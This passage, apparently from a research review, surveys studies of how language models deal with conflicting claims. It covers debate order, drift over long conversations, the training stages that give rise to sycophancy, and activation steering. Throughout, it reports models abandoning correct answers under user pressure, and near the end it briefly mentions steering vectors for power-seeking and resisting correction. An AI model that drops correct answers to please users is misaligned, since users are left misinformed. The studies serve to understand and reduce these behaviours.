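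| Speaking order | Strong model's influence | Group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong model first | 79.8% | 68.8% |
| Strong model last | 58.8% | 66.4% |

The weak models thus prevailed in 41% of these cases when they spoke first, compared with 20% otherwise. When the strong model spoke last, instructing it to be less agreeable restored 9.6 points of its influence and raised the group's accuracy by 1.6 points.

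The two results may be compatible because the models have different roles. Carro's judge reads a finished transcript and answers once. The participants in Xu, Hooi and Qiao's debates both read and write the transcript, and only the first speaker answers without having read anyone else's message, so an early answer can shape everything that follows. Zhang and colleagues (2026), whom Xu, Hooi and Qiao cite, gave debaters a set of viewpoints that the models had written independently, and the later viewpoints had more influence.

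Repetition may also contribute. A strong model that speaks last has already read messages from two copies of the same weaker model, which will often agree. The experiment placed the strong model before or after this pair, but never between them, so it can't separate the effect of speaking late from the effect of facing two matching answers.

Speaking first isn't always an advantage. In Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' two-model discussions, accuracy fell when the stronger model went first. The effect of order may depend largely on whether a model has already committed to an answer. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), participants ended with their initial option 92.2% to 96.6% of the time. When the researchers instructed a challenger to disagree, the probability that Qwen3.8-27B gave its own option fell by only 2.5 points. A first speaker may therefore have most of its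 influence before the others have answered.

### Drift over long conversations and reading

Models can also change their answers over a long conversation or after reading a book. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position, gave them a long task, and then asked again. In one set of tasks, pairs of models debated moral dilemmas and requests with safety implications, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words of political or historical material, or researched a topic online. The questions before and after were about political issues such as gun control.

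The table shows how often the stated position changed. The persuasion column is for attempts that relied on facts and evidence.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Online research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
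| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

Deliberate persuasion appears to change models' answers more than reading does, but the two kinds of task used different questions. For the safety requests, the researchers also chose only cases where one model in a pair complied and the other refused. The figures compare answers before and after a task, so they include any changes that unrelated text of the same length would have caused.

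The models' stated positions changed mostly early in a conversation. Their choices of action, such as whether to move a ventilator from one patient to another, changed more gradually throughout the conversation. When the models read texts instead, longer extracts from conservative works generally produced more changes, while progressive works had their effect early or not at all. The models began with mostly progressive answers, which left more room to move in the conservative direction.

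Geng and colleagues then examined which parts of the reading changed the models' positions. For selected texts and topics, they either removed the sentences most relevant to the topic or had the model read only those sentences. Conservative texts changed 90% of Grok 4's positions, both in full and with the 200 most relevant sentences removed. They conclude that the general framing of the material matters more than specific information about the topic.

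The result for Grok 4 supports only part of this conclusion, because either the relevant sentences or the rest of the text was enough on its own. Ten relevant sentences changed 77% of positions and 50 changed 90%, so a long text wasn't necessary. Grok 4 may have inferred the text's political side from almost any part of it and answered from that side. The theory of personas predicts this kind of inference from style and content. DeepSeek V3.1 changed far fewer positions, 17% with the full conservative texts and 7% without the 200 most relevant sentences. Its answers may have depended more on what the texts said about each topic, but the ten-point difference is only about three cases.

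## Sycophancy traced through the stages of training

Comparing copies of a model saved after each stage of training can help show which stage taught it to yield to users, which can't be determined from the finished assistant's behaviour alone. If the base model already yields, something in the pretraining text may be the cause. If only the later copies yield, the cause is more likely the model's training as an assistant. Several groups made this comparison in 2026 and reached conflicting conclusions.

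### The approval-rating explanation

The standard explanation for sycophancy used to be that people reward models for agreeing with them. Its main source is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). According to Yao and colleagues, the study found sycophancy in five leading assistants, then examined human preference data from Anthropic. A match with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

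Some evidence does not fit this account. In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that large pretrained models already tended to agree with opinions the user had stated, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. A year later, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of their tests on OpenAI's base models and found almost no sycophancy. Yao and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the use of flip rates, which combine push and firmness in one measure, and part to studies that treat deference and capitulation as the same behaviour.

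### Base models already rank sources

The 13 models come from five lineages and have 7 or 8 billion parameters. OLMo-2 and Tülu-3 have separate versions saved after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and at release. Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral each have only a base model and a released assistant. Tülu-3 starts from the Llama-3.1 base. The questions come from four multiple-choice sets, including MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects.

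The researchers measured deference by putting one sentence, such as "I think the answer is B", before a question. The sentences varied in who was speaking (the user, a stranger, a professor or the writer of a note), how reliable the speaker was and how strongly the speaker put the claim. A control sentence mentioned an option without endorsing it. The researchers read the probability of each option letter directly. They also sorted each model's correct answers into fifths by firmness, to compare a sentence's effect on models' answers of about equal firmness.

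Post-training made the models much firmer, increasing the top answer's lead over the runner-up by a factor of about two to twenty. On MMLU, the released assistants typically gave their top answer a probability of at least 89%, but they were right only 57% to 71% of the time.

The effect of a user's opinion did not shrink along with the model's lead. A plainly stated opinion moved Llama-3.1 by 2 to 4 in log-odds at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the chat format, the 70B base model had a typical lead of only 2.1, against 5.9 for the 8B assistant, so the same opinion could overturn far more of the 70B base model's answers.

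The base models also ranked the speakers much as the released assistants did. Yao and colleagues chose ten comparisons, such as a professor against an unreliable stranger, and checked whether the same sentence had the stronger effect on each base model and its released assistant. It did in 196 of 200 cases across the lineages and question sets.

But this ranking was fairly crude. In the base models, a professor's statement or the user's opinion raised the option's log-odds by about 1 more than merely mentioning it did. A stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time" had about the same effect as the mere mention. A Bayesian reader would treat such a stranger's choice as evidence against that option, yet no suggestion in the study made the option it named less probable. The mere mention had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement, so much of what looks like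 deference may be a tendency to repeat a letter that has just appeared.

Post-training raised the values for the professor and the user to 2 to 4 above a mention in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left them near the base level in models built on Llama-3.1. A penalty for the unreliable stranger appeared only after post-training, and it was small in the 7B and 8B models but about 4 in Qwen2.5 assistants with 14 billion parameters or more.

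De Marez and colleagues also found, in 56 models from six families, that instruction tuning mainly made correct answers firmer. It could make small models easier to mislead, but it usually made large ones harder to mislead. Across all the models, an expert's endorsement of a false answer caused flips 55% of the time, compared with 47% for a user who was very sure and 17% for one who was very unsure. A user who claimed to be a professor but endorsed no answer caused almost no flips, so a speaker's status mattered only when it came with an endorsement.

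### Objections after the model has answered

Yao and colleagues tested capitulation by letting the model answer, then replying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." In another version, they replied "I think the answer is B", where B was a wrong option. The table gives their MMLU results.

| | Base models | Released assistants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the question: extra push from a professor or the user, beyond a mention | about 1 | 2 to 4, or about 1 in models built on Llama-3.1 |
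| Bare objection: loosest fifth of correct answers dropped | 20% or less, except Qwen2.5 | over 50% |
| Bare objection: firmest fifth dropped | near 0% | 6–52% |
| Named alternative: firmest fifth switched | 0% (Mistral), about 50% (Llama-3.1) | about 25% (Qwen2.5) to 100% (OLMo-2) |

At every level of firmness, each post-trained model dropped more answers after a bare objection than its base did. This was already true after supervised fine-tuning. Later stages had no consistent effect: in Tülu-3, capitulation was highest after fine-tuning and DPO reduced it, whereas in OLMo-2 it grew at every stage. (OLMo-2's base model is missing from this comparison because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.)

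Naming an alternative had a much larger effect. Post-trained models switched to B on 12% to 52% of the questions they had answered correctly when "I think the answer is B" came before the question, and on 61% to 100% when it came after their answer. OLMo-2 changed all of its firmest answers at every post-training stage, and the Llama-3.1 and Mistral assistants changed nearly all of theirs. Tülu-3 changed between a third and three-quarters, depending on the stage.

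A user who disagrees after seeing the model's answer has considered that answer, which could justify giving the disagreement somewhat more weight. It doesn't justify dropping firm answers as readily as loose ones, which Yao and colleagues call compliance rather than an update on evidence. Qwen2.5's assistant behaved more sensibly, switching on nearly all of its loosest answers but only about a quarter of its firmest. Post-training can therefore produce an assistant that still changes its answers less often when it is more confident in them.

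The evidence that post-training makes models give in is strongest for bare objections, in which the user names no alternative answer. When the user did name an alternative, the Llama-3.1 base model changed about half of its answers, however firm they were. Base models also gave in to bare objections on one set of two-option questions, where rejecting one answer implies the other. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Genadi and colleagues in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time after a bare objection. Yao and colleagues' own test used single-letter answers and only two turns, so it doesn't show how a model would behave if it had first explained its reasoning.

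### Fine-tuning data as the source

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu-3 after each stage of training on three existing benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question after a rebuttal. The Perez benchmark measures how often a model agrees with the opinions of a user who has described their background and beliefs, where 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures how often a model giving personal advice validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing.

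| Benchmark | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu-3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu-3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
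| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu-3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference optimization raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes mostly from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

The three benchmarks don't support this equally. On SycEval, the base models had the highest sycophancy scores, and fine-tuning lowered them. On ELEPHANT, fine-tuning raised the scores a lot, but much of that rise may reflect a change of style. The benchmark counts sympathy and indirectness as sycophancy even if the model doesn't change its answer. Also, only 15% to 48% of the base models' ELEPHANT replies were coherent enough to score. On the Perez benchmark, the largest rise for Olmo 3 came during reinforcement learning on tasks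 with checkable answers, which followed preference optimization.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They averaged the difference in a model's activations between answers that agreed with the user and answers that didn't, then measured how strongly each dataset produced the same pattern. The average scores for fine-tuning and preference data were similar. But the models trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all for fine-tuning.

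This evidence is suggestive at best. The high-scoring datasets contained many personas and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the measure may partly detect a friendly tone. Adding the pattern to a model's activations made SmolLM3 and Tülu-3 clearly more sycophantic but had almost no effect on Olmo 3. The number of examples is also a poor measure of influence, because preference optimization trains on the difference between two answers. The preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones for all three models.

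Human approval could still have contributed indirectly, because much of the fine-tuning data came from other companies' models, which had already been through preference training.

### Sycophancy from neutral preference data

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) did find a large effect of preference optimization in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They used 1,000 MMLU questions that all 49 of their models answered correctly, and followed each with one of 17 objections. Eleven objections named no alternative answer, and six named a wrong one.

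| Correct answers abandoned | No alternative named | Alternative named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| Olmo 3, after DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| Olmo 3, final | 33.0% | 94.5% |
| Tülu-3, after supervised fine-tuning | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tülu-3, after DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| Tülu-3, final | 5.3% | 65.7% |

Olmo 3's preference data contained almost nothing like this test. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model wrongly backing down. The preferred answers were no more agreeable than the rejected ones. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

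Blank and colleagues traced the rise to the models that wrote the answers. For half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. After an objection that offered no alternative answer, the larger model abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers and the smaller one 0.6%. The student seems to learn this difference in sycophancy along with the other differences between the two models.

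Training on these pairs alone raised Olmo 3's sycophancy rate to 38.1%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers lowered it to 0.6%. Pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from the answers of 23 models raised the rate to only 21.1%. Tülu-3's rate had fallen after training on its original preference data, but rose to 27.0% with answers from the two Qwen models. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate.

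In most of these pairs, the more sycophantic teacher was also the larger one, so the student might be copying some other trait of capable models. The OLMo-2 pair helps separate the two explanations because its 7B model was more sycophantic than its 32B model. Training the student to prefer the 7B model's answers raised its sycophancy rate from 12.5% to 17.9%, while training it to prefer the 32B model's answers left the rate at 11.9%. This supports the sycophancy explanation. However, two Llama teachers had almost equal rates, 26.3% and 24.2%, and training the student to prefer the larger one's answers still raised its rate to 21.9%. The teachers' sycophancy therefore appears to be only part of the cause.

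These results weaken the simplest form of the approval-rating explanation, because Olmo 3 became much more sycophantic during preference optimization even though human raters weren't choosing agreeable answers. The results don't show that Sharma and colleagues were wrong about the data they studied, and rewards for agreement remain one of several possible causes of sycophancy.

### Yielding that begins during pretraining

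Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, traced sycophancy much further back in training. They tested 741 saved models from 30 lineages, 504 of them saved partway through pretraining. Each test begins with a short account of a moral situation, such as someone baking peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in the other. The user then states an opinion, objects without naming a verdict, or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict.

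At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B abandoned 46% of the planted verdicts even when the user made only a neutral remark. Huang and Cai therefore use the neutral remark as a control and count only the extra changes that pressure causes.

By this measure, most lineages already showed both deference and capitulation before post-training, but the behaviour appeared at different points:

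- In Olmo 3 7B, an opposing opinion caused 24 percentage points of extra changes at the end of the first pretraining stage. This rose to 59 points within 2,000 steps of midtraining, when the developers added data that included instructions.
- K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from its earliest available copy.
- Apertus 8B stayed low throughout pretraining, ending at 10 points, then rose to 27 after supervised fine-tuning.

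Sycophancy typically changed by 11 points, up or down, between the base model and the released one. The Olmo 3 result doesn't cleanly separate the effects of pretraining and assistant training, because its "base" model had already been trained on instructions. That early training can't fully explain the result, since Apertus's pretraining text also included instruction-style material and had no such effect.

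The models also differed in which cases they yielded on. Hermes-3 and Meta's own assistant both come from the Llama-3.1 8B base. In the peanut case, an opposing opinion raised the probability of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% for Hermes-3, but only from 49% to 60% for Meta's assistant. In general, a base model's response to pressure on each case did little to predict how the assistants trained from it would respond. An assistant's own post-DPO checkpoint predicted its pattern well, but another assistant built on the same base predicted it poorly.

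### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the studies test for sycophancy. Three of them tested the Llama-3.1 8B base model, and their figures for its sycophancy range from 6 percentage points to 59%.

| Study | Pressure on the Llama-3.1 8B base model | It gives way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yao and colleagues | Bare objection to its own correct answer | 20% or less in every fifth |
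| Yao and colleagues | Objection naming a wrong answer | about 50% |
| Yang and colleagues (SycEval) | Rebuttals naming a wrong answer | 59% |
| Huang and Cai (factual claims) | Opinion opposing a planted verdict, after subtracting changes under a neutral remark | 6 to 13 points |

SycEval's rebuttals always name a wrong answer, often with an invented justification or citation. Half of them come before the question, when the model hasn't yet given an answer, so they test deference rather than willingness to abandon an answer. For the other half, the prompt for base models ends with "Revised Answer", which suggests that the answer should change. The high scores for base models are therefore compatible with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models mostly keep their answers after a bare objection.

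Naming an answer also explains much of the capitulation that Huang and Cai found early in training. In the Olmo 3 base model, the opposing opinion caused 54 points of extra changes. Their formula attributes 42 of those points to deference to the verdict the user named and the other 12 to a weaker hold on the planted verdict. Bare objections had much less effect early in training, and "Are you sure?" caused hardly more changes than the neutral remark. A planted verdict may also be easier to dislodge than an answer the model chose itself.

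The effect of preference optimization also depends on how the objection is worded. DPO raised Olmo 3's score by 3 points on SycEval but by 19 points under Blank and colleagues' objections that named no alternative. Under their objections that named an alternative, the score was already 97.5% before DPO and had almost no room to rise.

The studies agree more closely where their models and tests overlap. All three that tracked Tülu-3 through DPO found that it capitulated less afterward. On factual claims, Huang and Cai's figures for Llama-3.1 8B also rise from base model to assistant, from 13 points to 37 in the chat format, as Yao and colleagues would predict. The evidence therefore suggests that models defer to a stated claim even before post-training, while the tendency to back down under a bare objection mostly comes later and depends on the developer's data.

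### What contradictory text could explain

None of these studies varied the amount of contradiction in the training text. Base models rank sources as one would expect if they had learned from texts of unequal reliability, as the models trained on invented newspapers did. But a model could learn the same ranking from stories and conversations in which people defer to professors, without seeing two sources disagree. Base models also don't penalize an unreliable stranger, which suggests that they have learned less about reliability than the ranking implies.

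Kim and colleagues' models relied less on the prompt after training on documents with a few internal contradictions. If web pages rarely contradict themselves, base models may defer so strongly to a mere mention because their training documents are too consistent.

Contradictory pretraining text is a poor explanation for the sudden increases in capitulation after fine-tuning or DPO, since the pretraining text was the same before and after. It could still influence which answers are easiest to overturn. In the model lineages for which Huang and Cai report the figure, the responses some pretraining checkpoints gave without any pressure predicted 30% to 45% of the variation across cases in how much the finished model yielded. Disagreement among sources could account for some of this.

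How much this matters would depend on the assistant. When a user named an alternative, Qwen2.5's assistant dropped loosely held answers far more often than firmly held ones, so it should be easiest to sway on disputed facts. OLMo-2's assistant gave up even its most firmly held answers, so a user could also change its answer about a fact on which every source had agreed.

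## What contradictory data does inside the network

Comparing saved versions of a model shows when its answers start to change, but not whether its weights already contained the competing answer. Researchers examine the model's activations to find out.

### Reading and changing activations

A language model has a stack of layers. At each position in the text, its activations form a long list of numbers, and the attention heads and other parts of each layer add to those numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

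A linear probe takes a weighted sum of a model's activations and checks whether the total passes a threshold. To build one that detects false sentences, a researcher records the activations for many sentences labelled true or false, then finds the weights that best separate the two groups. If the probe also sorts new sentences correctly, the activations contain information that distinguishes true sentences from false ones, although the model may not use it.

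Activation patching tests whether part of a network influences the model's answer. Suppose a model answers "five" to a question about one pool and "six" to a question about another. The researcher saves the activations of the part being tested from the second prompt, then runs the first prompt again with the saved activations substituted in. If the answer changes to "six", that part influences the answer.

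A steering vector changes a general trait of a model's behaviour, such as politeness. To make one, a researcher averages the model's activations over examples that show the trait and subtracts the average over examples that don't. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model writes should make its text more polite, and subtracting it should make the text less polite.

### Two answers about the same person

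*Where Knowledge Collides* fine-tuned four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of 2,000 invented people, 1,000 of whom had a second biography with a different university or employer. It also trained comparison models without the second biographies.

The models retained both answers. The researchers asked about each person in five wordings. For 49% of the people with conflicting biographies, GPT-2 XL ranked each answer first under at least one wording. In the other models, the figure was 65% to 69%. The two answers were so evenly matched that a slight effect of wording could change which came first.

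The researchers looked for where the conflict arises using the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion step to an earlier layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the two versions grew more certain at the same pace until layer 40. After that, the comparison version kept growing more certain, while the version with conflicting biographies became less certain. In the other three models, the two versions also diverged only in the last few layers.

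Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens and found that answers stored in the model and answers from the prompt separate clearly only in the second half of the network. The model may store the two facts much earlier, because the logit lens can miss information in earlier layers. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, asked Gemma-2-2B to continue sequences such as the days of the week. The logit lens recovered nothing before layer 18, but a more flexible, nonlinear probe recovered the right answer from layer 5 with 91% accuracy.

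The researchers then tried to change the model's answer from the second biography's version to the first's. They patched one layer at a time or amplified the 30 attention heads that contributed most to the answer they wanted. They repeated the procedure with real facts from DYNAMICQA. The table shows how often the answer changed.

| Model | Best single layer patched, invented people | 30 heads amplified, invented people | 30 heads amplified, real facts |
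| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 23.5% | 96.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 72.6% | 91.5% | 57.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 64.9% | 99.4% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.6% | 83.9% | 48.3% |

The researchers chose which heads to amplify for each question separately, and they had to know the desired answer to do so. The high success rates therefore don't mean that the models contain a ready-made switch. Multiplying the largest contributions to an answer by five should make that answer more probable almost by construction. Repeating the test with an answer the model had never learned would show how much of the success depends on a stored fact.

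The two answers also relied on many of the same attention heads, some of which may promote university names in general. When the researchers excluded heads that contributed strongly to both answers, only 7 to 14 specialised heads per question remained for invented people, and 5 to 11 for real facts. In three of the models, silencing only the specialised heads instead of all 30 raised the success rate for invented people from 43–48% to 82–99%. For real facts, narrowing the set this way didn't help in any model.

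A general switch would use the same heads for everyone. The researchers found 5 to 27 heads per model that were among the top contributors for at least half of the people. Patching these heads changed 5% to 52% of answers about invented people and 3% to 29% of answers about real facts. The researchers suggest that separate pathways retrieve the two claims and that the model gives whichever one the prompt activates more strongly. Their search was fairly coarse, so it doesn't rule out a shared mechanism.

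These results show that a second stored answer can be elicited, which fits Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, where probes recovered both the true and the false answer. The results don't show that training on contradictory data made the models easier to steer, because the comparison models had no second answer to elicit.

### Heads that both copy and recall

Earlier research on conflicts between a prompt and a model's memory had described two kinds of attention head, "context heads" that promoted the prompt's answer and "memory heads" that promoted the answer stored in memory. Silencing one kind should therefore make the model rely on the other source.

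*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* found that many attention heads can push a model either toward the prompt's answer or away from it, depending on the prompt. The researchers silenced individual heads in Gemma-2B while it answered questions about capital cities. Using prompts that contained a false sentence, they picked the four heads whose silencing most changed the probability of the prompt's answer. When they replaced the sentence with a coherent false passage, silencing two of those heads had the opposite effect. Silencing one of the two raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 13 percentage points with the sentence and lowered it by 17 with the passage.

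Helpful edits also interfered with one another. With a false passage in the prompt, the stored answer had a probability of 3%. Silencing the head that was most useful to silence raised this to 12%, and silencing the top three raised it to 24%, but silencing the top ten raised it to only 14%. Each edit changes the input to later layers, so a later head may no longer do what it did when the researchers tested it alone.

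The paper's theoretical analysis suggests that ordinary training produces such heads. It considers a two-layer network that must learn both to recall facts and to copy a word from earlier in the text. Under simplifying assumptions, training puts both abilities into the same second-layer head. That head needs a signal from a first-layer head to copy, so removing the first-layer head turns it into a recall head. A researcher who also silenced the second-layer head because it used to copy would destroy the recall they wanted.

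The researchers' method, JuICE, avoids this by running the model twice. Before these runs, it uses four examples to select attention heads whose effect has the same direction whether the prompt contains no conflict, a false sentence or a false passage. The first run saves those heads' outputs, and the second adds scaled copies of them. Across six kinds of fact, Gemma gave the correct stored answer despite a false passage 0.2% of the time without JuICE and 73.4% of the time with it. A version that ran the model only once reached 52.7%. With different heads and scaling, the method also made the model follow its prompt more often.

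The heads were identified using only questions about capitals, but they also worked for athletes, authors and companies. So there seems to be a fairly general way to shift a model between its prompt and its memory. *Where Knowledge Collides* found no general way to choose between two memories. The tasks themselves may partly explain the difference, because copying from the prompt and recalling from memory are different operations, while recalling either of two universities uses the same operation.

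Pandere and colleagues found that even silencing can work well against a short falsehood. In their three base models, silencing the five most important context heads cut the rate at which the models followed the prompt by 31 to 83 percentage points, while silencing random heads in the later layers made little difference. Mostly the same heads mattered before and after instruction tuning, though the tuning changed their strength. Further training can evidently change how much a model relies on its prompt without building a new mechanism.

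### Toxic text and easier steering

Neither study varied how much conflicting text a model saw in pretraining. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest experiment, which tested whether pretraining a model on more toxic text makes its toxicity easier to remove.

Their reasoning starts from geometry. A network often represents a feature, such as toxicity, as a direction in the space of its activations. If it has more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so steering along one also moves the activations along others. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature *i* as its greatest overlap with any other feature:

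entanglement of *i* = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. At 0, steering along the feature leaves the others alone. At 0.8, every unit of steering also moves the activations 0.8 units along some other feature.

Researchers trained a tiny network on three patterns over the same four symbols, giving it 12 features to represent in four dimensions. With that many features, the average entanglement can't be lower than 0.43, and it was about 0.8 for the common features. When one pattern was rare in the training data, its features were more entangled than the rest, but their entanglement fell towards the average as the researchers added examples of that pattern.

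They then trained Olmo-1B models on 20.1 billion tokens of filtered web text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in five-point steps. They kept the amount of filtered text constant and trained each version twice.

Probes identified toxic text more accurately in the model trained on 25% toxic data than in the one trained on clean data. The average gain across attention heads was only about one percentage point, but probes on more heads reached very high accuracy. This matters because the researchers steered only 30 heads.

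The next table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% toxic data, which gave the best results. Each cell shows the clean model first. The scores rate the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts. The last column gives the loss on ordinary text, which rises as steering damages the model.

| Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
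| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

The model trained on toxic text was more toxic than the clean model without steering and less toxic with it. Comparing the two at the same steering strength exaggerates the benefit, because medium and strong steering also did more damage to the model trained on toxic text. It is fairer to compare them at similar loss, which was about the same for the toxic-trained model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering. At those settings, the toxic-trained model scored much lower on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly higher on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3). Its trade-off between toxicity and loss is therefore clearly better on ToxiGen,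 but at best slightly better on Real Toxicity Prompts.

Toxic data also made preference training more effective. After DPO, the model trained on clean data scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and 29.7 on Real Toxicity Prompts, while the model trained on 10% toxic data scored 27.5 and 13.0, with almost the same loss. Supervised fine-tuning benefited only slightly. Beyond about 10% to 15% toxic data, the advantage stopped growing or shrank.

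### Would contradictory claims have the same effect?

There is some reason to expect a similar effect with facts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to represent a relation such as "capital of" in a simple linear form once its subjects and objects have appeared together often enough, about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. More text about a rival claim might likewise give the network a clearer representation of it.

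False text might also teach a network to separate true statements from false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on pairs of statements. Both statements were correct in 99% of the pairs, and both were random in the rest. The network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. After about 7,500 batches, it developed a direction that separated true statements from false ones. It also became less confident in its memorised answer when it had just read a false statement. The network did not develop this direction when every pair was correct.

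Their theory explains why a mixture helps. If a share *ρ* of the pairs is true, recognising which kind of pair it is reading lowers the network's loss on the second fact by

−*ρ* log *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log(1 − *ρ*).

The entropy of whether a pair is true is 0.06 nats when 99% of the pairs are true and 0.69 nats when half are. Adding falsehoods to the corpus, up to an even split, therefore strengthens the training incentive to track truth.

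Llama-3-8B, a finished model, showed signs of the same mechanism. Putting two false sentences before a question made the correct answer about 4.6 times less probable than putting two true ones before it. Adding a steering vector that pointed from false to true tended to make the correct answer more probable again.

Falsehood and bad character may overlap inside a network. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) steered a model towards a feature associated with a toxic persona. The model then predicted datasets of incorrect advice better and almost all the datasets of correct advice worse.

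Toxic text has its own vocabulary and tone, so a network can learn one direction for toxicity and use it on any subject. Rival claims such as "the pool closes at five" and "the pool closes at six" differ only in the time they give. For rival claims to share a direction, something has to connect them across subjects, such as a directory that gets every closing time wrong. Ravfogel and colleagues built in that connection by making the two statements in each pair either both true or both random. If errors are scattered among otherwise reliable pages, reading one false statement doesn't help the network predict the next.

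The paper's evidence that real falsehoods cluster is weak. It comes from news articles in which annotators had marked events as certain to have happened or not. Two events from the same article were both marked as not having happened about twice as often as chance would predict. But an article that correctly reports that a strike didn't take place isn't making a false claim.

Their training data also had a clear majority answer for every fact, and they define truth as that answer. An evenly split dispute has no majority answer for a truth direction to represent. Disputes about values raise a further problem, because the user may want either side.

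A clearer representation doesn't guarantee easier steering either. In Gemma-2-2B, Billa found that a nonlinear probe recovered every country from its capital, while the logit lens recovered only 28%. Probes at the middle layer could detect all five kinds of answer tested, but adding a steering vector there had no effect. Steering worked only in late layers, where the logit lens could also recover the answer. Slocum and colleagues found that training on false facts can move probe readings for true and false statements closer together.

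Control doesn't always require exposure to unwanted material, either. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the pretraining text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they later trained the models to refuse medical questions, the filtered models learned this better than one trained on unfiltered text. They contrast this with earlier findings that filtering out toxic text made alignment harder. Filtering may therefore affect knowledge of a subject differently from toxicity, and a disputed fact is more like subject knowledge.

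The toxic-data result is best treated as a hypothesis when applied to contradictory data. It seems most likely to hold where the opposing claims come from recognisable camps, and least likely where they are isolated errors.

### Contradictions in the steering examples

The examples used to build a steering vector can also contradict one another. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) corrupted such examples for six behaviours, including seeking power and resisting correction. They tested three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They built each vector from 800 pairs of responses, where one response in each pair showed the behaviour and the other did not.

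In one version, they swapped the labels on some of the pairs. A little algebra shows what to expect. If *d* is the average difference between the two responses and a share *e* of the pairs is reversed at random, the new vector is approximately

(1 − *e*)*d* − *e d* = (1 − 2*e*)*d*.

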